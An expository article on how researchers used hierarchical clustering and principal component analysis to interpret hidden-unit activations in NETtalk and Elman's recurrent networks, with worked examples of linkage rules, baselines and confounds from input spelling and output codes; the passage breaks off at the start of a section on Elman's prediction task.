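# Cluster and principal-component analysis of hidden units in neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s

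## Hidden activations, clustering and principal components

In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers used two general statistical methods, hierarchical cluster analysis and principal component analysis, to find out what artificial neural networks had learned. A trained network of that period could do its task, but its knowledge lay in thousands of numerical connection strengths that nobody could read directly. Researchers therefore recorded the activity of the network's internal units while it worked, and looked for groups and main directions of variation in the recordings. The best-known results came from NETtalk and from the work of Jeffrey Elman. NETtalk converted English spelling into speech sounds, and its internal activity formed a tree with vowels on one side and consonants on the other. Elman's networks read sentences word by word, and their activity yielded trees of nouns and verbs,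 and plots of sentences as paths. Several things besides learning can shape a tree or plot, so judging whether it shows what a network discovered requires knowing how the methods work.

### Hidden units and how training sets them

The networks in question consist of simple units in layers. Input units carry a code for the stimulus and output units carry the answer. Between them lies a layer of hidden units, so called because they have no direct contact with the outside. Each unit adds up the activity it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, write the activation $s_i$ of unit $i$ in NETtalk as

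$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-E_i}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. Activations therefore lie between 0 and 1. One extra unit, always at 1, gives every other unit an adjustable threshold.

The experimenter chooses the codes at the input and the output, but nobody specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. That falls to backpropagation, a procedure that corrects the weights a little after each example or batch of examples. The network computes its output $s_i$ for an input, and the procedure compares this with the correct value $s_i^*$. Each output unit gets an error signal

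$$\delta_i = (s_i^* - s_i)\,s_i(1-s_i),$$

in which the factor $s_i(1-s_i)$ is the slope of the S-curve at that point. A hidden unit $h$ has no correct value of its own, so its error signal comes from the units it feeds:

$$\delta_h = s_h(1-s_h)\sum_i w_{ih}\,\delta_i .$$

Each weight $w_{ij}$ then changes in proportion to $\delta_i s_j$, the error signal of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. Over many examples, the hidden units come to respond in ways that reduce the output error.

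Training has to begin from random weights, which in NETtalk lay between −0.3 and 0.3, because hidden units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The random start also leads hidden units to take on different functions in different runs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained many networks and could not find units in different networks that had the same function.

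The units within a single network were not much easier to interpret. The standard NETtalk had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. For each input, about 20% of the hidden units were highly active and most of the rest were nearly silent. A few units were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Such activity is usually called distributed. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, observed that in earlier, smaller networks a researcher could often work out what a hidden unit did from its weights and activations. This became difficult or impossible with hundreds of units and tens of thousands of weights.

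Researchers therefore studied the whole pattern of hidden activations. An input's activation vector lists the activations it produces in all the hidden units. This vector is a point in the layer's state space, which has one dimension per hidden unit. NETtalk has 80 hidden units, so each input corresponds to a point in 80 dimensions. Distances between points are meaningful even where single units are not, and a researcher can compare the arrangement of points in two networks without matching their units.

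### A hidden layer with memory

NETtalk took account of context by reading seven letters at once. For sequences of unlimited length Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used a different design, the simple recurrent network (SRN). An SRN has an additional set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After every step each hidden activation passes to its context unit over a connection with a fixed weight of 1.0, and at the next step the context units feed back into the whole hidden layer together with the new input. If $x_t$ is the code for the current word and $h_t$ the activation vector it produces, then

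$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $f$ is the S-shaped function applied to each unit, $W$ and $U$ are the weights from the input and context units, and $b$ holds the thresholds. The context units start at 0.5. A further set of weights leads from $h_t$ to the output, which in Elman's language networks was a prediction of the next word.

Backpropagation adjusts $W$, $U$ and the output weights but does not change the copying connections. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland point out that the learning procedure is local in time, meaning that it treats the copied state as just another input and does not trace errors back through earlier steps. Whatever the network retains about a sentence must be stored in $h_{t-1}$.

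In an SRN, a word has no activation vector of its own, because $h_t$ depends on everything that came before. Every later analysis therefore has to distinguish the word type, such as "cat" in general, from its tokens, which are its occurrences in particular sentences. Elman's 1990 experiment with simple sentences had 29 word types and more than 27,000 tokens, each with its own vector of 150 numbers.

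### Building a tree

Hierarchical clustering needs a measure of how far apart two vectors are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, $d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$. Correlation distance is $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two lists of activations. The two measures can disagree. The vector (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) is three times (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), so the correlation distance between them is zero, but the Euclidean distance is about 0.75. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used Euclidean distance in their analysis of NETtalk, and Rosenberg used $1-r$.

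The procedure itself is short.

1. Put every item in a group of its own.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of groups.
3. Merge the two closest groups, and record the distance at which they merged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group remains.

With $n$ items this takes $n-1$ merges. A dendrogram shows the result as a tree in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups merged. Cutting the tree at some height divides the items into groups.

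Step 2 hides a decision. Once groups have several members, the distance between two groups needs a definition, and this is the linkage rule. Single linkage takes the distance between their two nearest members. Complete linkage takes the distance between their two farthest members. Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs with one member in each group. (Rosenberg calls this last rule "centroid", a word that now usually means the distance between the groups' midpoints.)

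Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.6, are enough to show how much depends on the rule. The gaps between them are 1, 1.2 and 1.4, with no obvious break.

| Merge | Single linkage | Average linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 and 1, at 1.0 | 0 and 1, at 1.0 | 0 and 1, at 1.0 |
| Second | 2.2 joins 0 and 1, at 1.2 | 2.2 and 3.6, at 1.4 | 2.2 and 3.6, at 1.4 |
| Third | 3.6 joins the rest, at 1.4 | the two pairs, at 2.4 | the two pairs, at 3.6 |

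Single linkage adds one point at a time, in a chain. Complete linkage yields two pairs, which look like well-separated classes because of the long gap in height between the merges at 1.4 and 3.6. But the apparent boundary falls between the points at 1 and 2.2, which are closer together than those at 2.2 and 3.6. The point at 2.2 joins the one at 3.6 only because the pair on its left includes a distant point, at 0. A reader who saw the complete-linkage tree without the data would have good reason to report two categories.

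The same thing happens with real documents. In Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Single-link and complete-link clustering*, complete linkage splits 30 news documents into groups of 16 and 14. With single linkage, no cut gives a comparably balanced division, and the last eleven merges add documents singly or in pairs. The chapter describes the balanced tree as more useful for organising documents, which is reasonable for a search engine. But a rule that favours compact groups is a concern when the question is whether two classes exist at all. Complete linkage is also sensitive to outliers, since one distant item can change which groups merge. Stanford NLP's *Single-Link, Complete-Link & Average-Link Clustering* describes average linkage as a compromise between this sensitivity and the chains of single linkage, though on the four points above it gives the same result as complete linkage.

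None of the rules can show that there are no groups, because the procedure always performs $n-1$ merges and produces a tree whether the data are speech sounds or random numbers. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), distances fit a tree exactly only if, for any three items, no distance exceeds the larger of the other two. Three different points on a line always violate this condition because the longest distance is the sum of the two shorter ones.

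The cophenetic correlation coefficient measures how well a tree preserves the distances in the data. It is the correlation, over all pairs of points, between their original distance and the height at which the tree joins them. *mdendro* (2023), a paper on clustering software, traces it to Sokal and Rohlf in 1962. For the four points above, the coefficient is between 0.63 and 0.64 under all three rules. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11, which do form two pairs, the three rules agree on the tree and the coefficient is 0.99. The low value for the graded series indicates that a tree does not suit it, but the coefficient does not help in choosing between the chain and the two pairs, which fit about equally badly.

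Clustering is difficult in high-dimensional spaces because points tend to lie at similar distances from each other. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria clustered average activation vectors from a later reading network with 300 hidden units and found a mean distance of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Bullinaria concluded that clustering made little sense there, which seems too strong. Vectors of 300 independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would lie about 7.1 apart with a standard deviation of about 0.24. That is a spread of 3% of the mean, compared with 15% for the network, so the network's distances varied much more than those between such random vectors. But small differences in distance can still decide which groups merge, and a dendrogram doesn't show how small those differences were.

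### Principal components

A cluster tree shows which vectors are close together but not where they lie in the space. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, complained that it gives only an indirect picture of the space and plays down the movement from state to state as the network processes a sentence. One would like to follow this movement, the sentence's trajectory, in the space itself, but Elman's network had 70 hidden units, too many dimensions to draw. There was also no reason to expect the interesting differences to line up with individual units.

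Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original axes with new ones, rotated so that the first runs in the direction in which the data vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Elman's procedure was to freeze the weights of the trained network, run the training set through it and save every activation vector. From $n$ saved vectors one computes the covariance matrix

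$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} (P_{i\alpha}-\bar P_i)(P_{j\alpha}-\bar P_j),$$

where $P_{i\alpha}$ is the activation of unit $i$ for input $\alpha$ and $\bar P_i$ is that unit's mean. The diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and the others measure how far two units vary together. The new axes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions $v$ for which $Sv=\lambda v$. The number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along $v$. Since the eigenvalues add up to the total variance, $\lambda_k/\sum_m\lambda_m$ is the share that component $k$ accounts for.

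Take two hidden units and four inputs with activation vectors (0.8, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Both units have a mean of 0.5, and

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.05 & 0.04\\ 0.04 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0.09, points along the diagonal on which both units rise together. The second, with an eigenvalue of 0.01, points along the diagonal on which one unit rises as the other falls. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, so a plot of it alone would seem to lose little.

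Suppose an output unit receives the first hidden unit with a weight of +10 and the second with a weight of −10. The hidden states (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2), which lie at opposite ends of the first component, both give a sum of zero and the same output, 0.5. The states (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give outputs of 0.88 and 0.12. Only the second component, which has 10% of the variance, affects the output. PCA and clustering cannot reveal this because neither uses the output weights. Hidden states can therefore vary a lot in a direction that has little or no effect on the network's behaviour.

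PCA is also linear. States that lie along a half-circle differ in only one quantity, their position on the arc, but PCA needs two straight axes to describe them. Elman acknowledged this as a shortcoming, since the layers that receive the hidden activity may combine the components nonlinearly.

Points that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the full space of hidden activations. How much the plot leaves out varies with the network. In Bullinaria's reading network, the first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, about 24% together. That network had about ten times as many hidden units as its task required, but even in a version with only 30 units, more than 60% of the variance lay outside the first three components.

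### Where the structure in a picture can come from

These analyses are interesting because the structure they show may have been learned. If so, backpropagation adjusted the weights until inputs that call for similar outputs produced similar hidden states, and the tree or plot displays the result. The other possible explanations are more mundane, and most are easy to test.

After the example of the four points, the algorithm is the most obvious possible source of a misleading grouping. Changing the linkage rule or the distance measure shows whether a grouping depends on either, and Rosenberg reported similar results for NETtalk under complete linkage. To compare the tree with noise, one can shuffle each hidden unit's activations among the items and cluster again. This preserves the range of every unit but destroys the patterns across units. A tree that reflects real structure should have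 a better cophenetic correlation and clearer gaps than the shuffled ones. Statisticians have since developed formal tests from this idea. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, use simulated data to judge whether clusters could be artifacts of sampling, testing the tree join by join and correcting for the number of tests. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) describes the usual null hypothesis, that all the items come from one homogeneous distribution, most often a single Gaussian.

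Methods that start from labels need a check with random labels. Bullinaria applied discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates given groups, to 160 activation vectors from the 300-unit network. It perfectly separated not only two kinds of vowel but also randomly assigned groups.

Input and output codes can make some items more similar than others before training begins. The standard precaution is a local code, which gives each item its own unit, so that any two items are the same distance apart, $\sqrt{2}$. Elman coded words this way. Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded output speech sounds by features such as voicing and vowel height, which gave similar sounds similar targets. Rosenberg's later version used local codes for both input and output. When the input is a window of several letters, some windows are still more similar than others, even with local codes. Two seven-letter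 windows that share four letters in the same positions are $\sqrt{6}\approx 2.4$ apart, compared with $\sqrt{14}\approx 3.7$ for two that share none.

Even before training, a network usually maps similar inputs to similar hidden states, because random weights tend to preserve such similarities. Running the same analysis on a network with its initial weights gives a baseline for how much of the structure was already there. This baseline matters more in a simple recurrent network, because random context weights also carry a trace of the preceding words.

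Elman clustered one mean vector per word, averaged over all its contexts, and in a footnote reported Tony Plate's warning that this could produce groups without any learning. This can happen because small random weights keep the units on the nearly straight middle part of the S-curve, so a word's mean state depends roughly on its own code and the mean of the states before it. Two nouns that follow the same kinds of word have nearly the same mean context, while a noun and a verb do not. The remedy in Elman's footnote is to cluster individual tokens and confirm that each lies closer to tokens of its own type than to those of others. This shows that the network keeps words apart, but not that the division into nouns and verbs needed training. Comparing the results with those of an untrained network is a better test of that.

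Several of these possibilities arise from the statistics of the training data. English spells similar vowels with similar letters, and nouns occur in different places from verbs. One can cluster the raw counts directly and compare the resulting tree with the network's. If they match, the network may still have learned the pattern, but its tree is not evidence that it learned anything beyond the counts. One can also train a second network on text with the words in scrambled order, which keeps the word frequencies but removes the regularities of sequence. Repeating the training from other random initial weights helps show whether a result is specific to a single run.

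A grouping that passes all these tests may still play no part in the network's answers, as in the two-unit example above. To find out, one has to examine the output weights, or change the hidden activations along the direction that separates the groups and see whether the output changes.

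## NETtalk's vowels and consonants

NETtalk has 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The input units form seven groups of 29. Each group holds one character, with a unit for every letter and three more for punctuation and word boundaries. The network must produce the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle letter, and the three characters on either side serve only as context. The text then moves on by one letter. Because English often spells one sound with several letters, Sejnowski and Rosenberg assigned a silent symbol to every letter without a sound of its own. In "phone", the p is assigned the f sound, and the h and the final e are silent.

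The network they analysed had learned the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary, with 95% of the phonemes correct. A version without hidden units, in which the inputs fed the outputs directly, levelled off at 82%. A weighted sum of the letters in the window is therefore enough to pronounce most letters correctly, so much of the activity in the hidden layer could reflect the spelling fairly directly.

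### The tree of letter-to-sound pairs

Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the hidden layer was organised by letter-sound pairs, such as c pronounced as k and c pronounced as s. They averaged the activations over all occurrences of each pair in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers, which they clustered with Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within the vowels, the next most important variable was the letter, so different sounds of the same letter tended to cluster together. The consonants followed what Sejnowski and Rosenberg called a mixed strategy, based more on how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), describing the same tree in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, dropped this qualification and wrote that consonants clustered by similarity of sound. The earlier wording is safer because the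 later chapter presents no new analysis.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the procedure with three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchy, with some differences in detail. They suggested that if networks that do the same job agree only in the patterns across groups of units, the wiring between individual neurons may reveal little about how a brain area works, and neuroscientists should look for stable properties in groups of cells.

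The agreement among the three networks makes it unlikely that the division into vowels and consonants was an accident of one random start. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported no measure of how closely the trees matched, and the networks shared not only their task but also their training words, clustering method, and input and output codes.

### What the output code supplied

NETtalk's output code already contained a phonetic analysis of English. Of the 26 output units, 21 mainly represented articulatory features, which describe how the mouth makes a sound, and five represented stress and syllable boundaries. The target for p was "labial" (made with the lips) and "stop" (made by blocking the air). The target for b added "voiced" (made with the vocal cords vibrating), so the two differed in a single feature. Backpropagation alone would therefore encourage similar hidden activity for p and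 b, whatever their spelling.

In *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, Verschure (1992) sorted the published features by how often they occurred in vowels and in consonants. Only 8 of 24 features occurred in both, and the overlap was small. For example, "unvoiced" described 12 consonants and one vowel. Verschure concluded that the designers had put the division between vowels and consonants into the network themselves and then mistaken it for a result of learning.

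The count exaggerates the separation. Verschure listed "labial" and the first "front" position as separate features, but the appendix to the 1987 paper assigns them to the same output unit, as it does five other pairs of consonant and vowel positions. Merging these pairs and dropping "unvoiced", which is just the absence of voicing, leaves 17 units. Six of them give a position in the mouth for both vowels and consonants. Averaged over the 17 vowels and 33 consonants in the table, two vowels differ in about 4.1 of the 17 units, as do two consonants, while a vowel and a consonant differ in about 5.3. Some consonants have targets closer to a vowel's than to another consonant's. The target for p differs in two units from that for the vowel of "bit" and in five from that for n.

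Verschure's main point still holds after this correction, because vowels and consonants hardly share the other eleven units. Every vowel has a unit for high, medium or low, and every consonant has one for its manner of production, such as "stop" or "nasal". Only the compound sound at the start of "one", a w and a vowel under a single letter, has both. (Verschure also listed one consonant, in "logic", with purely vowel-like features, but the symbol stands for the second vowel of that word.) The stress units, which Verschure did not count, also separate the classes. The target for a vowel included a level of stress, while other letters had an arrow pointing towards the stress. The network therefore had to distinguish vowels from consonants at almost every letter to produce the correct output.

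Verschure used the same argument in a longer treatment, *Connectionist explanation*, to explain why the three networks agreed. The targets were the same in every run, so in Verschure's view every network would always form the same clusters.

An experiment at Purdue University suggests that "always" is too strong. Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989), in *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, rebuilt NETtalk with 32 output units for articulatory features. They trained one network on transcribed speech from English-speaking first-graders and another on Spanish, then trained the Spanish network on the English material. After 25 passes, its cluster hierarchy differed from that of the English-only network, although the English targets were the same. Some pairs involving u and i were now grouped with m, n, t and d instead of with the main group of vowels. The targets alone therefore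 do not determine the tree. This result is compatible with the agreement among Sejnowski and Rosenberg's networks, because previous training in another language is a much bigger change than a new set of small random weights.

### The same analysis with local codes

A direct test of the objection is to remove the phonetic features from the output. Rosenberg had done this in 1987, at the suggestion of the computer scientist Jerome Feldman. Rosenberg's network again had 80 hidden units, but each of its 55 output units stood for one phoneme or special symbol, and none stood for stress. In this local code, a vowel was no more similar to another vowel than to a consonant.

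The training was also more extensive, with ten passes through 16,000 dictionary words. On 1,000 words chosen at random from the rest of the dictionary, the network got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right. Rosenberg recorded the hidden activations for these new words and averaged them by phoneme, over all spellings, to get mean vectors for 48 phonemes. He left out the windows that the network got wrong, although including them made no significant difference. He used $1-r$ as the distance between two phonemes and clustered them by average linkage, which he called "centroid".

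The division into vowels and consonants appeared again. One main branch contained only vowels, and the other contained consonants, with two exceptions that both begin with a glide (w or y), the kind of consonant closest to a vowel. This is good evidence that the division does not depend on articulatory features or stress marks in the output.

Further down, the vowels divided by how far forward the tongue is. The front vowels, as in "Pete", "bit", "bet", "bake" and "bat", separated from the back vowels, as in "boot", "book", "father", "bought" and "boat". The central vowels of "about" and "but" then split off from the back group. The next divisions followed tongue height. For example, the vowels of "Pete" and "bit" separated from the lower front vowels.

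The consonants formed between five and ten groups, which Rosenberg described as organised around typical letters. Some groups, such as the nasal sounds around n, would fit a phonetic description just as well. Others are difficult to explain except by spelling. The group around t, for example, contained the first consonants of "test", "thin", "this", "chin" and "shin". The mouth makes these sounds in different ways and places, but the letter t can stand for all five, including the "ch" sound in "nature" and the "sh" sound in "nation".

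Rosenberg then used factor analysis to examine ten vowels more closely, leaving out diphthongs, in which the tongue moves during the sound. Factor analysis tries to account for the correlations in a data set with a few underlying patterns. Rosenberg started from the principal components of the correlations among the ten mean vectors and rotated them with the Varimax method, which looks for axes that are easier to interpret because most items have either a large or a small value on each. A factor in this analysis is a pattern of activity across the 80 hidden units. A vowel's loading on a factor is the correlation between that pattern and the vowel's own mean vector. If $\ell_{ak}$ is the loading of vowel $a$ on factor $k$, the correlation between vowels $a$ and $b$ is approximately

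$$r_{ab} \approx \sum_k \ell_{ak}\,\ell_{bk}.$$

The vowels of "boot" and "book" had loadings of 0.909 and 0.901 on the second factor, which alone accounts for a correlation of about 0.82 between them.

Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance, in almost equal shares. The vowels with the highest loadings on the first factor were those of "bought", "father" and "bat", and Rosenberg interpreted this factor as lowness of the tongue. The highest loadings were for "boot" and "book" on the second factor, interpreted as backness, and for "Pete" and "bit" on the third, interpreted as frontness. Some vowels did not fit this pattern. The unstressed vowel at the start of "about" is central but had a loading of 0.68 on the frontness factor, which Rosenberg called an anomaly. The vowels of "bet" and "bun" had no loading above 0.55, and Rosenberg described loadings below that level as generally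 unreliable.

To compare these factors with phonetics, Rosenberg used linear regression to predict textbook values for the place and height of the tongue in each vowel from the three loadings. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.96 for both place and height. A regression with three predictors can fit ten vowels fairly well by chance. Even meaningless predictors would explain a third of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Rosenberg's significance tests account for this, and both fits were still highly significant ($F(3,6)=25.37$ for place and 23.41 for height).

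### Errors and spelling

If the arrangement of the vowels in the hidden layer affects the output, the network should mix up vowels that are close together in that layer. Rosenberg tested this on the same 1,000 words and tabulated how often the network gave each of the 48 phonemes in response to each correct phoneme. Rosenberg then clustered the phonemes by their patterns of responses, as before.

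The network rarely confused vowels with consonants. It made so few errors of most kinds that there was little structure to analyse, apart from four pairs of consonants that it often interchanged, such as the two th sounds of "thin" and "this". It made more errors on vowels, which formed three main groups: front vowels, high back vowels and non-high vowels. This time the analysis needed four factors. The regressions gave correlations of 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height, and both narrowly missed significance.

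Rosenberg had left out the wrong answers when averaging the hidden activations, so the errors themselves did not cause the similarity between the errors and the hidden layer. But the similarity is weak evidence that the network used this arrangement of vowels, because a shared spelling alone makes two vowels easy to confuse and would also make their mean hidden vectors similar.

Rosenberg's second check examined spelling directly, without a network. Rosenberg counted how often each letter spelled each of the ten vowels in the dictionary's 20,000 words. The table had a row for each vowel and seven columns, for a, e, i, o, u, y and other letters. The same factor analysis and regression recovered the place of the tongue with a correlation of 0.95, almost as well as the hidden layer had. The correlation for the tongue's height was 0.79, which was not significant.

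The three correlations for each property are not quite comparable, since the regressions on errors and spelling had four predictors and the one on the hidden layer had three. Adjusted $R^2$ corrects for this. With $n$ items and $k$ predictors it is

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1},$$

and it can be worked out from Rosenberg's $F$ values.

| Data | Predictors | Place: $r$ | Place: adjusted $R^2$ | Height: $r$ | Height: adjusted $R^2$ |
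|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Spelling | 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The correction hardly affects the result for place, but for height it widens the gap between the hidden layer and the spelling table. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height may require several letters. The letter o, for instance, can spell the low vowel of "pot" or the high vowel of "pool", and the following letter helps to tell them apart. Rosenberg predicted that a network given only one letter at a time would have trouble with height. The idea is plausible, but ten vowels are too few to establish such a difference firmly.

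Rosenberg concluded that similar vowels have similar spellings in English, and that this explains much about the hidden layer. Comparing the factor loadings with the spelling table vowel by vowel further supports this conclusion. The columns on the right give the percentage of cases in which each vowel was spelled with the letters shown.

| Vowel in | Main factor | Loading | a | e or i | o | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
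| bought | 1 | 0.81 | 42 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| father | 1 | 0.77 | 33 | 1 | 67 | 0 |
| bat | 1 | 0.75 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boot | 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 51 |
| book | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| bun | 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 |
| Pete | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| bit | 3 | 0.79 | 2 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| about | 3 | 0.68 | 25 | 36 | 26 | 14 |
| bet | 3 | 0.50 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 0 |

(The vowel of "Pete" was spelled with y in the remaining 39% of cases.)

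The three factors could just as well be called "a", "u" and "e or i". Spelling also helps explain vowels that do not fit the phonetic labels. The vowel of "bun" is often spelled with u, like the vowels of "boot" and "book", though it is not a high back vowel. The first vowel of "about" has no typical spelling, but e and i together are its most common letters, which may be why it loaded on the frontness factor.

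The resemblance arises because the input code is local. For a given phoneme, the average input in the middle of the window is the list of its spelling percentages, so the rows of the table estimate the network's mean inputs. Small random weights largely preserve the differences between these means, so some of the vowel map should be visible before any training. Rosenberg did not report the same analysis for an untrained network. The better result for height might come from learning or from the six surrounding letters, which were part of the input but are not in the spelling table.

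McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found a similar map in a version of Llama 3.2, a large language model that learned from text and had no access to sound. They trained a linear classifier to predict a word's phonemes from the vector that represents the word at the model's input. It was correct for about 96% of words, compared with 42% for a classifier trained on random vectors. The classifier gave them one direction in the model's vector space for each phoneme. In a PCA plot, the directions for vowels were roughly grouped from front to back and, within each group, ordered by how open the mouth is, with some clear exceptions.

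McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. For a word such as "leet", they subtracted the direction for its vowel, added the direction for the vowel of "bet", and asked the model for rhymes. As they made the change larger, the model's answers tended to switch to words with the new vowel. Rosenberg's study included neither such an intervention nor a random baseline. The origin of its map is clearer, however, because NETtalk's input was limited to seven letters, whereas a language model's training text can contain rhymes and even descriptions of pronunciation.

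### Why the lower branches differ

Two papers published in the same year gave nearly opposite accounts of how NETtalk organised its knowledge of English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree grouped vowels by letter and consonants more by sound. The tree in Rosenberg's own paper grouped vowels by tongue position, which is a property of their sound, and consonants by letter.

The two studies differed in several ways, and neither varied these differences one at a time. The most likely explanation for the vowels grouping by letter is that Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged over letter-to-sound pairs. The vowel sounds in "bat" and "bake" therefore both came from windows with an "a" in the middle. The same input unit was on in all these windows, which makes grouping by letter easy. Each English vowel letter has many sounds, so there were many pairs to group this way.

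Rosenberg averaged over all the spellings of each phoneme, so a vowel was no longer tied to a single letter. It could still resemble other vowels spelled with a similar mix of letters, and in English those tend to have similar tongue positions. The two vowel trees may therefore reflect the same underlying similarity. If so, the change from grouping by letter to grouping by tongue position came from the averaging and is not evidence that the network had learned something different.

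This explanation does not work for the consonants. Averaging by letter-to-sound pair should have encouraged grouping by letter there too, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg found more grouping by sound. The output code is a more likely explanation. With articulatory targets, t and d differed only in voicing, so training would be expected to give them similar hidden activity. With local targets, t was as different from d as from m, so the main similarity left was in the input. That would explain the t, p and g groups in Rosenberg's tree. Many consonant letters also have only one common sound, so the tree of pairs often had no other pair with the same letter to group them with.

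The Purdue networks support this account. Like Sejnowski and Rosenberg, Tenorio and colleagues used articulatory outputs, letter-to-sound pairs and complete linkage, and they also found that English vowels grouped by letter. The consonants were mixed. The pairs with t formed their own group, but m and n grouped together, as did s, v and f. A separate volume of trees with the same title, by Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1990), shows both kinds of grouping in the final English tree. The letters k and c joined early when both were pronounced as k, and so did the two th sounds under the letter t.

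In the Spanish network, consonants formed largely phonetic groups, including nasals, voiced velars (made at the back of the mouth) and voiceless alveolars (made behind the upper teeth). Spanish is less informative, however, because most of its letters have only one sound, which leaves little opportunity to group by letter.

The distance measure may also have contributed. If a pair occurs in only a few words, its mean vector stays close to those few activation patterns, with some units very active and others nearly inactive. The mean for a pair that occurs in hundreds of different windows has more moderate values. Euclidean distance is sensitive to this difference in strength, but correlation distance is largely unaffected by it. Rosenberg did not report a tree based on Euclidean distance, so the size of this effect is unknown.

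The choice of words might also explain the difference. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used the most common words in English, which are also among the most irregular, and averaged over the words the network had learned. Rosenberg trained on most of a dictionary and averaged over new words. A more irregular vocabulary has more sounds per letter, which could have strengthened the grouping of vowels by letter in the earlier tree. The choice of words less easily explains why consonants grouped by sound.

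The division between vowels and consonants survived all of these changes and also appeared in the Purdue network for English, which makes it the most secure result of the NETtalk analyses. However, the networks may not have had to learn it. Rosenberg's spelling table covered only vowels, so it could not show whether the letters also explain this division.

NETtalk's inputs could themselves separate vowels from consonants, because the network saw seven letters at a time and vowels and consonants have different neighbours. The local code for a single letter does not separate them, since it places b as far from k as from a. Suppose an invented language has 5 vowels and 20 consonants, all equally common in their class, that vowels and consonants strictly alternate, and that each letter has one sound. Averaged over all its occurrences, every consonant has the same surroundings, so the mean windows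 of any two consonants differ only in the middle letter and are $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ apart. The same is true of any two vowels. The mean windows of a consonant and a vowel also differ in all six surrounding positions. Each of these positions adds $5\times(1/5)^2+20\times(1/20)^2=0.25$ to the squared distance, which makes the total distance $\sqrt{2+6\times0.25}\approx 1.87$. Any of the usual linkage rules would therefore divide these mean inputs perfectly into vowels and consonants without a network.

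English is less regular than this, so the effect in real text would be smaller. Clustering the mean seven-letter windows could measure it, but neither of the 1987 papers reports doing this. Tenorio and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the input could explain all the interesting behaviour of their networks. They based this on the networks' errors and learning as well as on the trees, but did not cluster the inputs alone.

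They did, however, repeat the cluster analysis during training, and some of those results suggest that learning mattered. In the English network, the vowels became more separate from the other letters, and the distance between the two main clusters grew from 2.8 after five passes to 3.4 after 25. The greater distance alone is weak evidence, because hidden activations often spread out as the weights grow. The Spanish trees are more informative. After two passes, a, e, i and o formed a group, but u and y were among the consonants. After four passes, i was among the consonants too. The vowels all grouped together only at the sixth pass, within a larger cluster that included the symbols for word and sentence boundaries. By the tenth pass, they had left that larger cluster.

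If the hidden layer had simply passed on a division already clear in the letters, the vowels should have been together from the beginning. The evidence is limited because the first tree was made after two passes, not before training. The items in the tree also changed from pass to pass, because Tenorio and colleagues paired each letter with the sound the network actually produced, and the number of pairs fell from 109 to 53 as its errors disappeared. Their output code described sounds by articulatory features, so the gradual separation of the vowels could also have come from the targets. Tracking the same division in a network with local outputs, starting from the untrained weights, would avoid both the late first tree and the feature-based targets.

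## Elman's tree of nouns and verbs

In his 1990 experiment with simple sentences, Elman used local codes for both input and output, so no input or output unit stood for "noun" or "animal". The network was trained only to predict the next word, so any similarity between words in its hidden layer had to come from word order. The local codes avoid the problem with NETtalk's output code, but word order can shape a tree even without learning.

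### The prediction task

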